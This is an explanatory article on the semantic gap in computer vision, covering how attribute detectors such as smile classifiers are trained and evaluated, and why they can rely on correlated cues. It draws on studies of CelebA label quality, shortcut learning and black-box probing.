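# The semantic gap in computer vision and why an attribute detector classifies an image as it does

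## Images, attributes and the semantic gap

A computer stores a photograph of a smiling face as a grid of numbers. Each square of the grid, called a pixel, holds three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue light at that spot, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A small picture, 227 pixels on each side, contains 154,587 numbers. No single number stands for a mouth, and nothing in the file marks where the face ends and the wall behind it begins. A person looking at the same picture sees the smile at once and may also see that it is polite.

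Computer vision is the branch of computer science that aims to turn the numbers that make up an image into descriptions like "smiling". The semantic gap is the mismatch between what a computer can extract from an image and what the image means to a person. An attribute detector is a program designed to bridge this gap for one property at a time. Many detectors now give the right label most of the time. Explaining why a detector gave a particular label to a particular photograph is a separate problem, because it can reach the right label in a way that no person would.

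### A smile detector

A smile detector is a classifier: a function that takes an input and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes, here "smiling" and "not smiling". Most classifiers compute a score, a single number f(x), from the image x, and then compare it with a threshold. A score above the threshold yields the label "smiling". Engineers often squeeze the score into the range from 0 to 1 so that they can read it as a probability. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, did this with the usual function when they trained their face networks:

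p(smiling | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x)))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The threshold for assigning the label is a separate choice that depends on the use. A camera that takes a picture when it detects a smile can have a low threshold, since some wasted shots are acceptable. A historian counting smiles in an archive may prefer a high one. The same photograph, with the same score, can therefore get different labels in the two uses.

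Engineers train f rather than write it by hand. They start with a function that has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and run it on labelled examples, which here are photographs that people have marked as smiling or not. For each photograph they calculate a penalty, commonly minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the function gave to the correct label. If the face is smiling and the function returned 0.88, the penalty is 0.13; if it returned 0.12, the penalty is 2.12. An automatic procedure then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and goes through the whole collection many times. The labels are the procedure's only information about what "smiling" means, so it can produce any function that reproduces them well enough.

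CelebA, which Liu and colleagues built for their experiments, is a standard source of labels for faces. According to its official page, MMLab's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, it holds 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, each photograph with 40 yes-or-no attributes. A professional labelling company labelled the photographs. The attributes range from "Eyeglasses" and "Wearing Hat" to "Pointy Nose", "Young" and "Attractive", and the yes-or-no labels cannot record degrees, such as a partial smile. Liu and colleagues trained their networks on about 160,000 photographs of 8,000 people, fitted the final classifiers on 20,000 photographs of another 1,000 people, and tested on 20,000 photographs of the remaining 1,000. Nobody in the test photographs appeared in the training ones, so memorising faces could not raise the test results.

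An attribute is a visual property that people can name and that many kinds of object share, such as "smiling", "furry" or "has a wheel". Both a cat and a coat can be furry. An attribute detector is a function that takes an image and returns a score for the presence of one attribute. Someone who gives it images and reads the scores, without using anything about its inner workings, is treating it as a black box. A customer who sends photographs to a company's server and gets only scores back has to treat the detector this way. The company's own engineers may do the same, because a network's parameters are almost unreadable.

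### How engineers have built detectors

Around 2009, engineers still chose by hand what a detector could measure. In *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009) counted the colours, textures, edge directions and "visual words" (small local patterns that recur across many images) inside a box drawn around each object. They also made separate counts for six cells within the box, since wheels, for example, tend to be near the bottom of an object. This gave 9,751 numbers, called features, for each object. A classifier for "furry" or "has wheel" then learned which features to add up and with what weights. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, provided the labels by marking 64 attributes on about 12,000 objects of twenty kinds.

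Deep networks also learn their features during training. A deep network is a series of simple computations arranged in layers, and training sets the weights in every layer. Liu and colleagues used several networks in sequence. The early ones located the face, and another computed features from it. The researchers first trained the face-locating networks on 1.2 million images in 1,000 general object categories, and the feature network to tell 8,000 people apart. They then adjusted the networks using attribute labels, trained a simple classifier for each attribute on the features, and averaged its scores over several overlapping crops of the face.

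The system averaged 87% accuracy across the 40 CelebA attributes, compared with 81% for FaceTracer, an older system that relied on hand-made colour and edge features. The margin was smaller for "Smiling", at 92% against 89%. Accuracy varied much more between attributes than between methods, from 99% for eyeglasses and hats to 68% for "Big Lips" and 66% for "Oval Face".

Some of that spread reflects how common an attribute is, since a function that never returned "bald" would still be right about everyone with hair. Some probably comes from the labels, because two people will put the cut-off for "big" in different places, whereas glasses are either there or not. Farhadi and colleagues found that pairs of Mechanical Turk workers agreed on about 84% of labels for the attributes in their study, and that the researchers agreed with one another no more often.

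The newest kind of detector doesn't need anyone to label smiles. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of a network for images and a network for text. Training pulls the output for a photograph towards the output for its own caption and pushes it away from the outputs for other captions. To detect smiles, a user types "a photo of a smiling person" and uses the similarity between that text and an image as the score. The method extends to categories that nobody labelled, but *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) points out that it typically still needs a name or a description. The meaning of "smiling" comes from the way people write captions, and the wording is one more choice, since "a happy person" will give somewhat different scores. Vision-language models, such as the current versions of GPT and Gemini, can take an image together with a question in ordinary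 sentences.

### What the semantic gap is

The standard definition of the semantic gap comes from research on image search. In December 2000 Smeulders, Worring and colleagues, in *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years*, reviewed some 200 works on systems that search pictures by their visual content instead of by keywords. They defined the semantic gap as the mismatch between the information that one can extract from visual data and a user's interpretation of the same data in a given situation. They blamed most of the disappointment with the early systems on a failure to recognise it.

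In that definition, the information that can be extracted from an image depends on current methods. In 2000 it was colour counts and edges, and now it is the features of a deep network, so better extraction can narrow the gap. The interpretation is whatever a person takes the picture to show, which may go well beyond what is visible in it. The definition ties this interpretation to a user, because a picture has meaning only for somebody, and to a situation, because the same person looks for different things on different days. A program that becomes much better at extraction can therefore still miss the user's interpretation if it has no information about who is asking or why.

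Smeulders and colleagues distinguished the semantic gap from the sensory gap, which is the gap between an object in the world and the information in a description computed from a recording of it. Different three-dimensional objects can produce identical flat images. Objects also block one another from view, and changes in lighting alter how they look. A man photographed halfway through a word may look exactly like a man smiling, and neither a program nor a human viewer can tell which he was doing from that photograph alone. The semantic gap can remain even when the recording is perfect.

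The width of the semantic gap depends a good deal on how varied the pictures are. Smeulders and colleagues call a set of images a narrow domain if its appearance varies in limited and predictable ways, as in frontal views of faces against a clear background. In a broad domain, the variation is unlimited and unpredictable even among pictures with the same meaning. The broadest domain they named was the internet. A model of the face can use the fact that eyes sit above mouths, but no comparable model exists for pictures in general. CelebA falls between narrow and broad because every picture contains a face, but poses vary and backgrounds are cluttered.

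Narrowing the image domain cannot close the whole semantic gap, because users may still judge the same image differently. CelebA labels the same photographs for both "Eyeglasses" and "Attractive". An accuracy of 81% on "Attractive" means that the networks matched one labelling company's judgement 81% of the time. Another user's judgement might be quite different.

Barz and Denzler (2020), in *Content-based Image Retrieval and the Semantic Gap in the Deep Learning Era*, give a hard example, a painting by Georg Achen of a woman looking out of a window in an old castle. One person might search for it as a woman at a window, another as a picture of daydreaming, and others by its title or its melancholy. Farhadi and colleagues make a similar point with a cat, which can be a pet, a pest or a predator depending on the context. A photographer picking pictures for an album would count a posed grin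 as a smile, while a psychologist studying enjoyment might not.

Suppose users A and B interpret the same image x differently, so that I_A(x) ≠ I_B(x). A detector g that receives only the image returns one output g(x), which cannot equal both interpretations. Adding layers or training images will not help, because the missing information is not in the image. The detector needs some information about the user as a further input, such as a text prompt.

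In the reverse case, two very different images have the same meaning. Barz and Denzler observe that people generally consider a caterpillar and a butterfly much closer in meaning than a human and an ape, although the human and the ape look more alike. A close-up of a baby's grin and a few pen strokes on a napkin can both show a smile while having almost no pixel values in common. Giving such images the same label is difficult in practice but possible in principle, because a function can map any number of different images to one output. Training on varied examples is one way to find such a function.

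In *Mind the Gap*, Hare, Lewis and colleagues split the semantic gap into a lower gap, between computed features and the names of objects, and an upper gap, between those names and the image's full meaning. A system may correctly find people and buildings in a picture but be unable to recognise a demonstration involving police and students. Both gaps can close in a simple setting, such as a robot identifying parts on a conveyor belt, where only the name of the part matters.

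People who search real archives rarely want just a named kind of object. Hare and colleagues cite a study of requests to film archives in which 68% asked for at least one unique thing, such as a particular driver winning a particular race on a given day. Others want the first or last occurrence of something, which can't be determined from pixels alone. Hare and colleagues also noted that most automatic methods were working on the lower part of the gap, between image features and names. An attribute detector does too, because it only produces a score for a name.

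### Attributes as a bridge

Researchers took up attributes because these seemed to connect the two sides of the semantic gap. Parikh, in *Visual Attributes for Enhanced Human-Machine Communication*, describes attributes as mid-level concepts, between low-level features such as texture and high-level concepts such as "beach" or "car". Programs can detect attributes and people can understand them, so they can be used to communicate in both directions. A user looking for a missing relative could ask for faces like a given one but thinner, and a program could justify the label "polar bear" by reporting that the animal is white and furry.

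Attributes also let a system describe things it cannot name. Farhadi and colleagues wanted a program to describe an unknown animal as "furry with four legs" instead of "unknown", and to point out what was odd about a known one, such as a dog with spots. Their system could learn a new category from a written list of its attributes, and it classified objects about as accurately this way as it did after training on several example images. In the same year, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) showed in *Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* that a layer of attributes makes it possible to detect object classes without any training images of them.

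But the words people already have are not always enough to tell objects apart. Farhadi and colleagues gave a simple classifier the attribute labels that people had supplied, which ruled out detector errors, and it chose the correct one of twenty object classes only 74% of the time. A cat and a dog can share every attribute on the list. To improve on this, the researchers added 1,000 attributes that were simply useful splits of the data, such as "cats and dogs have it but sheep and horses don't". These help the classifier, but they have no names, so they can't be used to explain anything to a person.

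Attributes are also reliable for communication only if each detector responds to the property it is named after. If the "furry" detector has learned some other property that tends to accompany fur, its output is still labelled "furry", and the person reading it will misunderstand what was detected.

### Whether accurate models have closed the gap

The best models have closed most of the semantic gap between pixels and common labels. They have made less progress on the meaning behind those labels, and on what an image means to a particular user in a given situation, which the 2000 definition of the gap includes.

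As late as 2020, Barz and Denzler concluded that the semantic gap in image retrieval had, if anything, grown. They tested a series of milestone systems from the deep-learning years on two search tasks. One was to find other photographs of the Oxford building shown in the query. The other was to search 25,000 photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, for pictures that shared a concept with the query, such as "sunset" or "portrait". Performance rose steadily from system to system on the buildings but fell slightly on the concepts.

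That is a fair reading of those systems, which their builders had tuned to match fine visual detail. It applies much less to models that learn from captions or from broad sets of categories. Those models have since become the usual starting point, and label accuracy is no longer the obvious weakness.

Two detectors can assign the same labels for different reasons. For example, two smile detectors might correctly classify the same 92% of a test set. The score of one depends on the curve of the mouth, and the score of the other depends on the cheeks, which rise in nearly every smile in the collection. Telling them apart would require pictures in which the mouth is curved but the cheeks aren't raised, or the reverse, and an ordinary collection may contain very few.

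Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, came at the grounds indirectly, by asking what models treat as similar. Their tool was the odd-one-out task from cognitive science, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one that does not belong. A network has no opinion on the matter, but it turns each picture i into a list of numbers x_i, its representation, and the researchers can measure the similarity of two pictures as the dot product

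S_ij = x_i · x_j

which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The pair with the highest similarity belongs together and the remaining picture is the model's odd one out. Accuracy is the share of triplets on which this matches the choice of most people. Guessing gives 33%.

People gave answers for image triplets at different levels. Some triplets had two images from one category and a third from another. Others had three images from the same category that differed subtly, or three from broadly different categories, where the answer depends on an abstract similarity.

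| Kind of triplet | Models as originally trained | Agreement among people | Models after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from one class, one from another | 82–94% (classifiers and image–text models) | 89% | up to 93% |
| All from one category | 46–63% | 66% | 59–63% |
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 62% | 66–69% |

Many models predicted people's judgements at class boundaries about as well as people predict one another's, but across broad categories the weakest model was barely above guessing. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out. Most of the vision models picked the cat, because they gave more weight to background colour and texture than to the kind of animal. One classifier placed lizards close to certain plants and fruits for a similar reason.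 It could still name a lizard correctly, but it relied on similarities that a person would not give as reasons.

The evidence is indirect, because a map of similarities shows which properties organise a network's representation as a whole, and a particular label might still depend on sensible ones. The representation can also be corrected. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a "teacher" model to a large set of human odd-one-out answers, used it to produce answers for ten million new triplets, and retrained other models on those. On the broad triplets, the retrained models matched the majority's choice more often than people agreed with each other, which is possible because individuals often depart from the majority. The retrained models also got better at ordinary tasks, improving in 32 of 40 comparisons when given one labelled example per class.

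Two general-purpose models of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, performed about as well as the better original vision models or slightly better, but fell well short of the retrained ones. Newer versions have since replaced both, but the limits the researchers list are more lasting. Their models don't account for the context in which someone judges similarity, and human representations may vary between individuals and cultures. In terms of the original definition, the retraining brought the models closer to an average person in no particular situation.

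Comparing heatmaps with human gaze bears more directly on why a detector assigns a label. A heatmap colours each region of an image by how much it mattered to the score. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compares heatmaps from several types of network with eye-tracking records of people looking at the same birds, chest X-rays and emotional faces. The match varied with the type of network, the kind of picture and the measure used. On natural images, one network type's heatmaps covered almost exactly the same area as human gaze, but the strong and weak spots within that area were almost uncorrelated with those of the gaze. Even a close match would not show that a person and a detector use the same feature, since both may depend on the mouth, the person on its curve and the detector on visible teeth.

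The most recent test is based on a puzzle by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A rabbit runs past, a speaker of an unknown language calls out "gavagai", and the listener cannot tell whether the word means rabbit, running or something else. Ogata and colleagues turned this into a benchmark, published in November 2026. A model gets one picture that shows an unnamed concept and a few that do not, and must decide whether further pictures show it. In the artificial half of the benchmark, every picture shows an animal with a controlled shape, texture and pattern, and exactly one of these attributes defines the concept. Models are scored on balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5.

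Image encoders such as CLIP, which only compared each new picture with the examples, did badly, scoring 0.61 or 0.62 overall. They reached 0.70 to 0.75 when the concept was a shape but about 0.54 when it was a pattern. The strongest vision-language models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, scored 0.90 and 0.89 when told that the concept was a single shape, texture or pattern. Some models still had trouble identifying the attributes in the pictures. When the researchers gave the open model InternVL3.5-38B the true attributes of every picture instead of having it identify them, its score rose from 0.68 to 0.96. The other half of the benchmark used photographs of 297 newly described species. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.98 at telling a species from others in the same phylum, a very broad grouping, and 0.76 at telling it from others in the same genus.

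Without the instruction about shape, texture and pattern, the two leading models fell to 0.75 and 0.71 on the artificial pictures. Ogata and colleagues conclude that models struggle to work out which kinds of attribute to consider. Much of this difficulty would remain even if a model saw every attribute correctly. Suppose the example picture has a cat's shape, a woolly texture and a striped pattern. If a concept can be any combination of attributes, there are seven possibilities: each attribute alone, each of the three pairs, and all three together. A second picture that does not show the concept, but is also woolly and striped with a different shape, rules out "woolly", "striped" and "woolly and striped". Four possibilities remain, and they classify some pictures differently. For example, "cat-shaped" includes a smooth cat with stripes, but "cat-shaped and woolly" does not.

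The benchmark counts that cat as an instance because its designers decided that one attribute defines each concept. A model that isn't told this rule would have to guess it, and so would a person. The main results don't include a human score, so it is unknown how well people would guess. Part of the lost accuracy comes from this rule, which the images don't show.

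## Whether a detector detects what its name says

A smile detector gets its name from its training labels. Whether it responds to smiles is a further question, because smiling was probably not the only thing that the photographs labelled "smiling" had in common. The argument has four steps:

1. Training pushes a detector's outputs towards the labels on the training images. It puts no direct constraint on the output for any other image.
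2. In the training images, some attributes nearly always appear together, as a curved mouth and raised cheeks do.
3. Many different functions therefore fit the labels about equally well.
4. The builders would have called any of these functions a smile detector, so the name doesn't tell a user which one they got.

### Four photographs and four rules

Suppose a training set contains four photographs. In two of them the person has a curved mouth and raised cheeks, and the label is "smiling". In the other two the person has neither, and the label is "not smiling". Four simple rules classify all four photographs correctly: a person is smiling if they have a curved mouth, if they have raised cheeks, if they have both, or if they have at least one of the two. All four rules would still be 100% accurate if the training set had ten thousand more photographs of the same two kinds.

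Two more photographs distinguish them, each showing one feature without the other. One shows a person with a curved mouth, as in a stiff pose, and the other shows a person with raised cheeks, as when someone squints into the sun.

| Photograph | "Mouth" | "Cheeks" | "Both" | "Either" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: mouth curved, cheeks raised | smiling | smiling | smiling | smiling |
| Training: neither | not smiling | not smiling | not smiling | not smiling |
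| New: only the mouth curved | smiling | not smiling | not smiling | smiling |
| New: only the cheeks raised | not smiling | smiling | not smiling | smiling |

Each rule gives a different pair of answers to the new photographs, so the answers identify the rule. One new photograph would not be enough, because "mouth" and "either" give the same answer to the mouth-only picture.

If a rule can depend only on these two attributes, exactly four rules fit the training set. Mouth and cheeks have four possible combinations. The training labels determine the answer for two of them, and the answer for each of the others can be yes or no, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 rules. Adding a third attribute that always accompanies the other two, such as visible teeth, gives eight combinations, six of them undetermined, and 2⁶ = 64 rules. The 40 attributes in CelebA have about 1.1 trillion combinations. Many are impossible,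 but the dataset has only 202,599 photographs to cover the rest.

In real photographs, one attribute sometimes appears without the other, and each such photograph is evidence against some of the rules. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, measured a correlation of 0.683 between "Smiling" and "High Cheekbones", the CelebA label closest to raised cheeks. A correlation of 1 means that two labels always agree, and 0 means that knowing one does not help predict the other. Since about half the faces have each label, the two labels match on roughly 84% of the photographs. A detector that only reproduced the cheekbone labels would therefore score about 84% on "Smiling". Liu and colleagues' networks scored 92%, so they must have used something more, but a combination of mouth and cheeks could have produced that score.

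Accuracy on new photographs from the same collection doesn't show whether a detector detects what its name says, because the same attributes occur together in those photographs too. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many functions that do equally well on held-out examples. They found that such functions can behave very differently on other kinds of images, even when their training runs differed only in the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines things like a network's starting weights.

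Which function a network learns depends on more than chance. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built a larger version of the four-photograph case. In their training images of simple shapes, properties such as colour, shape and size always changed together, so any one of them was enough to predict the label. In the test images, they no longer changed together. With three classes, a network that relies entirely on colour scores 100% when the test labels are colours and 33% when they are shapes. Two of the three types of network scored almost exactly this, and the third also preferred colour, but less strongly. On photographs of faces, the networks preferred ethnicity, then gender, then age. The order barely changed over ten runs with different starting weights.

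Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preference to simplicity, because a simple cue takes less to describe and far more settings of a network's parameters implement it. Networks therefore tend to use whichever sufficient cue is simplest for them, which may not be the one people had in mind. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a network meant to tell stars from moons used their position instead, because stars had always been in the top right or bottom left of the training images and moons in the other two corners.

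### Wheels and metal

In 2009, Farhadi and colleagues described how an attribute detector can learn something other than the attribute it is named for. If a "wheel" detector is trained on cars, motorbikes, buses and trains, every wheel in its training images is surrounded by metal. The detector may learn to respond to the metal instead, and then it will fail on a wooden carriage.

In one collection of images, covering twenty kinds of object, the correlation between the labels "wheel" and "metallic" was 0.71. In a second collection, covering twelve other kinds, including carriages, mugs and statues, it was only 0.17. When detectors trained on the first collection were run on the second, their predictions for the two labels correlated at 0.56, so they had carried over much of the link between wheels and metal to images where it was much weaker.

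To weaken the link, Farhadi and colleagues chose features by making comparisons within one kind of object at a time:

1. Take only the cars, and train a classifier to tell those with a visible wheel from those without. Both groups are metallic, so metal doesn't help.
2. During this training, add a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the classifier's weights. This drives most weights to exactly zero. Keep the few features that still have a weight.
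3. Do the same for motorbikes, for buses and for trains.
4. Pool all the features kept, and train one "wheel" detector on every kind of object, using only those features.

This brought the correlation between the predictions down to 0.28, much nearer the true 0.17. It also helped with tasks in which the meaning of the attribute matters. When the system reported that an object lacked something typical of its kind, such as a visible wing on an aeroplane, it was correct 68% of the time, up from 55%. When it reported an unexpected attribute, it was correct 47% of the time, up from 25%.

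### Furry or brown

Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman (2014) pointed out in *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share* that this method fails if the two attributes also occur together within each kind of object, and that a single kind may have so few examples that chance correlations appear. In their example, a program should learn "furry" from pictures of animals, but the furry animals are also brown, have ears and live on land, so a standard method may well learn "brown" instead.

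Their solution was to train all the attribute detectors together and make unrelated ones compete for features. People first sort the attributes into groups, such as colours, textures and shapes. Training then minimises

L(W) + λ Σ_d Σ_l ‖w_d^(S_l)‖

where L(W) is the usual penalty for wrong labels, and w_d^(S_l) is the list of weights that the detectors in group S_l give to feature d. The bars stand for the length of that list, the square root of the sum of its squares, and λ sets how much this second term matters. Suppose that one feature has a weight of 3 in the "brown" detector and 4 in the "red" detector. Both are colours, so the cost is √(9 + 16) = 5. If the weight of 4 is in the "furry" detector instead, the lists are separate and the cost is 3 + 4 = 7. Sharing a feature is therefore cheaper within a group than across groups.

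If the labels "furry" and "brown" always occurred together, competition alone could not separate the features that belong to each. Grouping the attributes helps because "brown" can share features with "red", and red things are often not furry.

The results below are for 25 attributes from the collections of Farhadi and colleagues. The score is mean average precision, which is higher when a detector does better at ranking images with the attribute above images without it.

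| Test images | Standard detectors | Competing detectors |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of object | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Exceptions among familiar kinds, such as a cat with its ears hidden | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| All images of familiar kinds | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The standard detectors did better than the competing detectors where the old correlations still held and worse where they broke, as expected if part of their accuracy came from correlated attributes. Jayaraman and colleagues call the competing detectors' losses on familiar images mild, although here their score was a fifth lower. A collection of animals showed the same reversal with smaller differences, but on a collection of birds the competing detectors did better on every kind of test.

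Changing the training images can also help. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) trained networks to name one of four shapes, using images where the texture usually matched the shape. One small network was right on 89% of matching images but only 6% of those where texture and shape conflicted. Guessing would give 25%, so the network was using texture. When training began with random textures, accuracy on the conflicting images rose to 81%, while accuracy on the matching ones fell by less than two points. This remedy requires knowing in advance which cue to randomise.

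### When people disagree about the attribute

Separating "furry" from "brown" assumes that people agree on which things are furry. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people independently label 1,000 CelebA photographs for all 40 attributes. The two agreed on at least 95% of the photographs for only 12 attributes. They disagreed on 3 photographs for eyeglasses and 141 for smiling. For "Oval Face" (466), "Pointy Nose" (490) and "High Cheekbones" (512), they disagreed about as often as if they had tossed coins.

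Someone who asks why a detector called a face oval may want to know which features of the image raised the score. That question has an answer even if people disagree about what "oval" means, because the detector computes its score from the image. The person may instead want to know what makes the face oval, but people don't agree on a property to check the detector against. An explanation such as "the jaw is narrow" could therefore be true of the detector and still give no reason to think the label is correct. The lack of an agreed property also makes it hard to argue that an "Oval Face" detector responds to the wrong attribute.

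The accuracy of an oval-face detector is also weak evidence that it detects oval faces. In one large sample that Wu and colleagues examined, CelebA labels about 24% of the faces as oval, so a function that always answered "not oval" would match about 76% of those labels. Liu and colleagues' networks matched 66% of the labels on their own test photographs.

Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of CelebA photographs that contain the same face image, and checked whether both copies had the same labels. The "Pointy Nose" labels differed in 860 pairs, but the "High Cheekbones" labels differed in only 343. So whoever labelled CelebA seems to have applied a fairly repeatable standard to cheekbones, even though Wu and colleagues' two annotators did not share one. That standard may have been smiling, since *Exploring Correlations in Multiple Facial Attributes through Graph Attention Network* (2018)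 suggests that people are more likely to see high cheekbones in someone who smiles. If so, a detector could reproduce the labels well while largely detecting smiles. Smile classifiers may also respond to cheekbones, since in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) changing images to alter a smile classifier's score also moved a cheekbone classifier's score.

Labels can also be wrong when the attribute is clear. Wu and colleagues estimate that about 21% of the faces labelled in CelebA as not having a slightly open mouth do have one. They trained four kinds of network on the original labels, and all four matched about 94% of the original test labels but only 85–86% of the corrected ones. Training on corrected labels raised the match with the corrected test labels to about 95%. One network's average heatmap focused clearly on the mouth when it was trained on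 the corrected labels, but not when it was trained on the original ones. A heatmap is weak evidence of what a network uses, but the lower accuracy on the corrected test labels also suggests that the networks trained on the original labels had learned their errors.

For some attributes, the picture may not show what the label names. Wu and colleagues cropped photographs to the face and found that 56% of the faces labelled as wearing a necklace showed no necklace. They suspect that the original labellers saw the full pictures. A detector trained on the crops can match such labels only through some other cue, perhaps makeup or a dressed-up look.

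Park and He trained a classifier to predict CelebA's "Attractive" label from the other 39 labels for each face, without the image, and it was correct 79% of the time. Liu and colleagues' networks, which did have the images, reached 81%. The figures come from different test sets, and the networks may have used other information, but nearly all of their accuracy could have come from attributes such as youth, makeup and weight. Park and He also trained separate classifiers for the faces that CelebA labels male and female. Smiling generally raised the predicted chance of "Attractive" for women and lowered it for men. They argue that accurate prediction cannot validate a label like this, because a model can also reproduce the labellers' double standards.

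Some attribute labels come from a classifier rather than from people. *MAAD-Face* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) examined Labelled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,200 photographs with 74 attributes. An automatic classifier had produced the attribute labels, so a detector trained on them learns to imitate that classifier. The labels matched human judgement only 72% of the time.

### Whether context is fair evidence

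One could argue that the smile detector's use of the cheeks is no mistake. Raised cheeks are good evidence of a smile, and a person looking at a blurred photograph would use them too. Farhadi and colleagues accept that relying on a correlated attribute is not necessarily undesirable. Jayaraman and colleagues' method fails on some blurred images and tiny objects, where the surroundings would have helped.

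A detector can reasonably guess from context when new images resemble its training images. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) reports that a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 object categories, links graffiti to freight cars and bird feeders to hummingbirds. Both links make sense for photographs from the web. Kang (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removed small patches of ImageNet pictures one at a time and found that some labels depended heavily on cues that are harder to defend, such as watermarks. Networks of the same design but trained differently varied substantially in how much they relied on such cues.

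A cue that predicts the label very well in training may be missing when people use the detector. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink was excellent evidence in the training images because it reflected the doctor's judgement, but a tool meant to inform that judgement will receive images without the ink.

Jayaraman and colleagues answer the defender by pointing to how people use attributes. Someone who searches a shop for "pointy-toed" shoes will be annoyed if the detector returns black ones because the pointed shoes in its training set were mostly black. A system that describes unfamiliar objects has the same problem, because new objects combine attributes in new ways. Their reply seems right for any detector whose label people take in its ordinary sense. A detector that responds to "mouth or cheeks"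 is good enough for a camera that only needs to catch most smiles. But a user who reads the output as "smiling" should still know about the cheeks, so they can predict which faces the detector will get wrong.

### Whether larger models remove the problem

Larger training sets contain more exceptions, such as smiles without raised cheeks, and each one increases the training loss of a detector that uses only the cheeks. One might therefore expect models trained on billions of captioned images to rely much less on accidental cues.

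Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested this on 194 public CLIP-type models. They measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. To find worst-group accuracy, they split the test images by every combination of label and misleading cue and reported the accuracy of the lowest-scoring group. In CelebA the task was to recognise blond hair and the misleading cue was gender, so the hardest group was usually blond men. UrbanCars has two misleading cues, the background and a nearby object. Its images show a city or country type of car pasted onto a city or country background, beside an object such as a traffic light or a cow.

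| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Rank correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change when only model size grows (points) | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

Model size predicts ordinary accuracy well but barely predicts resistance to two misleading cues. Enlarging the model helped in 12 comparisons and hurt in 13, so the average loss of 4.2 points does not reflect a steady decline. More data and better data both helped more consistently. Among collections of roughly two billion images, models trained on a carefully filtered one averaged 79% on the worst UrbanCars group, against 54% for an unfiltered one. Two models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 83%, scored 86% and 31% on that group.

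So the objection is partly right, because varied and well-chosen data do weaken the correlations that the argument depends on. The evidence on model size is more limited. Sarridis and colleagues tested models of up to 3.6 billion parameters, and the correlation between size and the UrbanCars result rose from 0.05 to 0.19 when they used a different set of text prompts. Other measurements suggest that reliance on such correlations is still common. In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026), CLIP's accuracy on one test fell from 81% to 51% when only the colours changed, and *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) reports reliances in both CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8.

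*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test for models that answer questions about images. It started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and narrowed them down to 124 in which a misleading cue explained the error. For instance, an open umbrella on a sunny day can lead a model to answer that it is raining. None of the 15 models tested scored above 38% on these questions, though guessing would score 41%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

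The questions were selected from GPT-4o's mistakes, which exaggerates the gap, most of all for GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues also made new pictures for each question with the same cue, and the best model reached 51% on these. Newer models have replaced most of those 15, but the leading models in Ogata and colleagues' benchmark still lost accuracy without a hint about which attributes to consider.

Yang and colleagues also trained one of the smaller models further on pictures with misleading cues. Its accuracy on kinds of cue not included in this training rose from 35% to 78%, so a model can learn to resist such cues in general. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points. They conclude that the model's normal performance had depended partly on the shortcuts, as the defender of context would also expect. Some of the loss may instead have come from the further training itself,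 because training on a narrow set of examples can damage a model's other abilities.

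## Studying the detector as a black-box function

To learn which rule a smile detector follows, an engineer can examine its internals or test it from outside. The usual reason to test from outside is the semantic gap. Each layer of a deep network turns one list of numbers into another until a single score comes out. An engineer can print every list, but the individual numbers have no labels, and training does not require them to match anything people have a name for, because the penalty depends only on the final score.

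The detector's input and output are much easier to understand than the numbers it computes in between. A person can see cheeks, a hat or a dark room in the photograph, and the output is a score for an attribute with an ordinary name. So a person can replace a curved mouth with a straight one and report in plain words that the score falls, without interpreting the intermediate numbers.

Changing the input and observing the score helps explain a detector only if people can describe the change. The effect on the score of adding 3 to the blue value of a single pixel, for example, is about as informative to a person as a raw weight. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) develops a formal framework for this approach and argues that the meaning of an explanation depends largely on what it means to vary the input in the chosen way.

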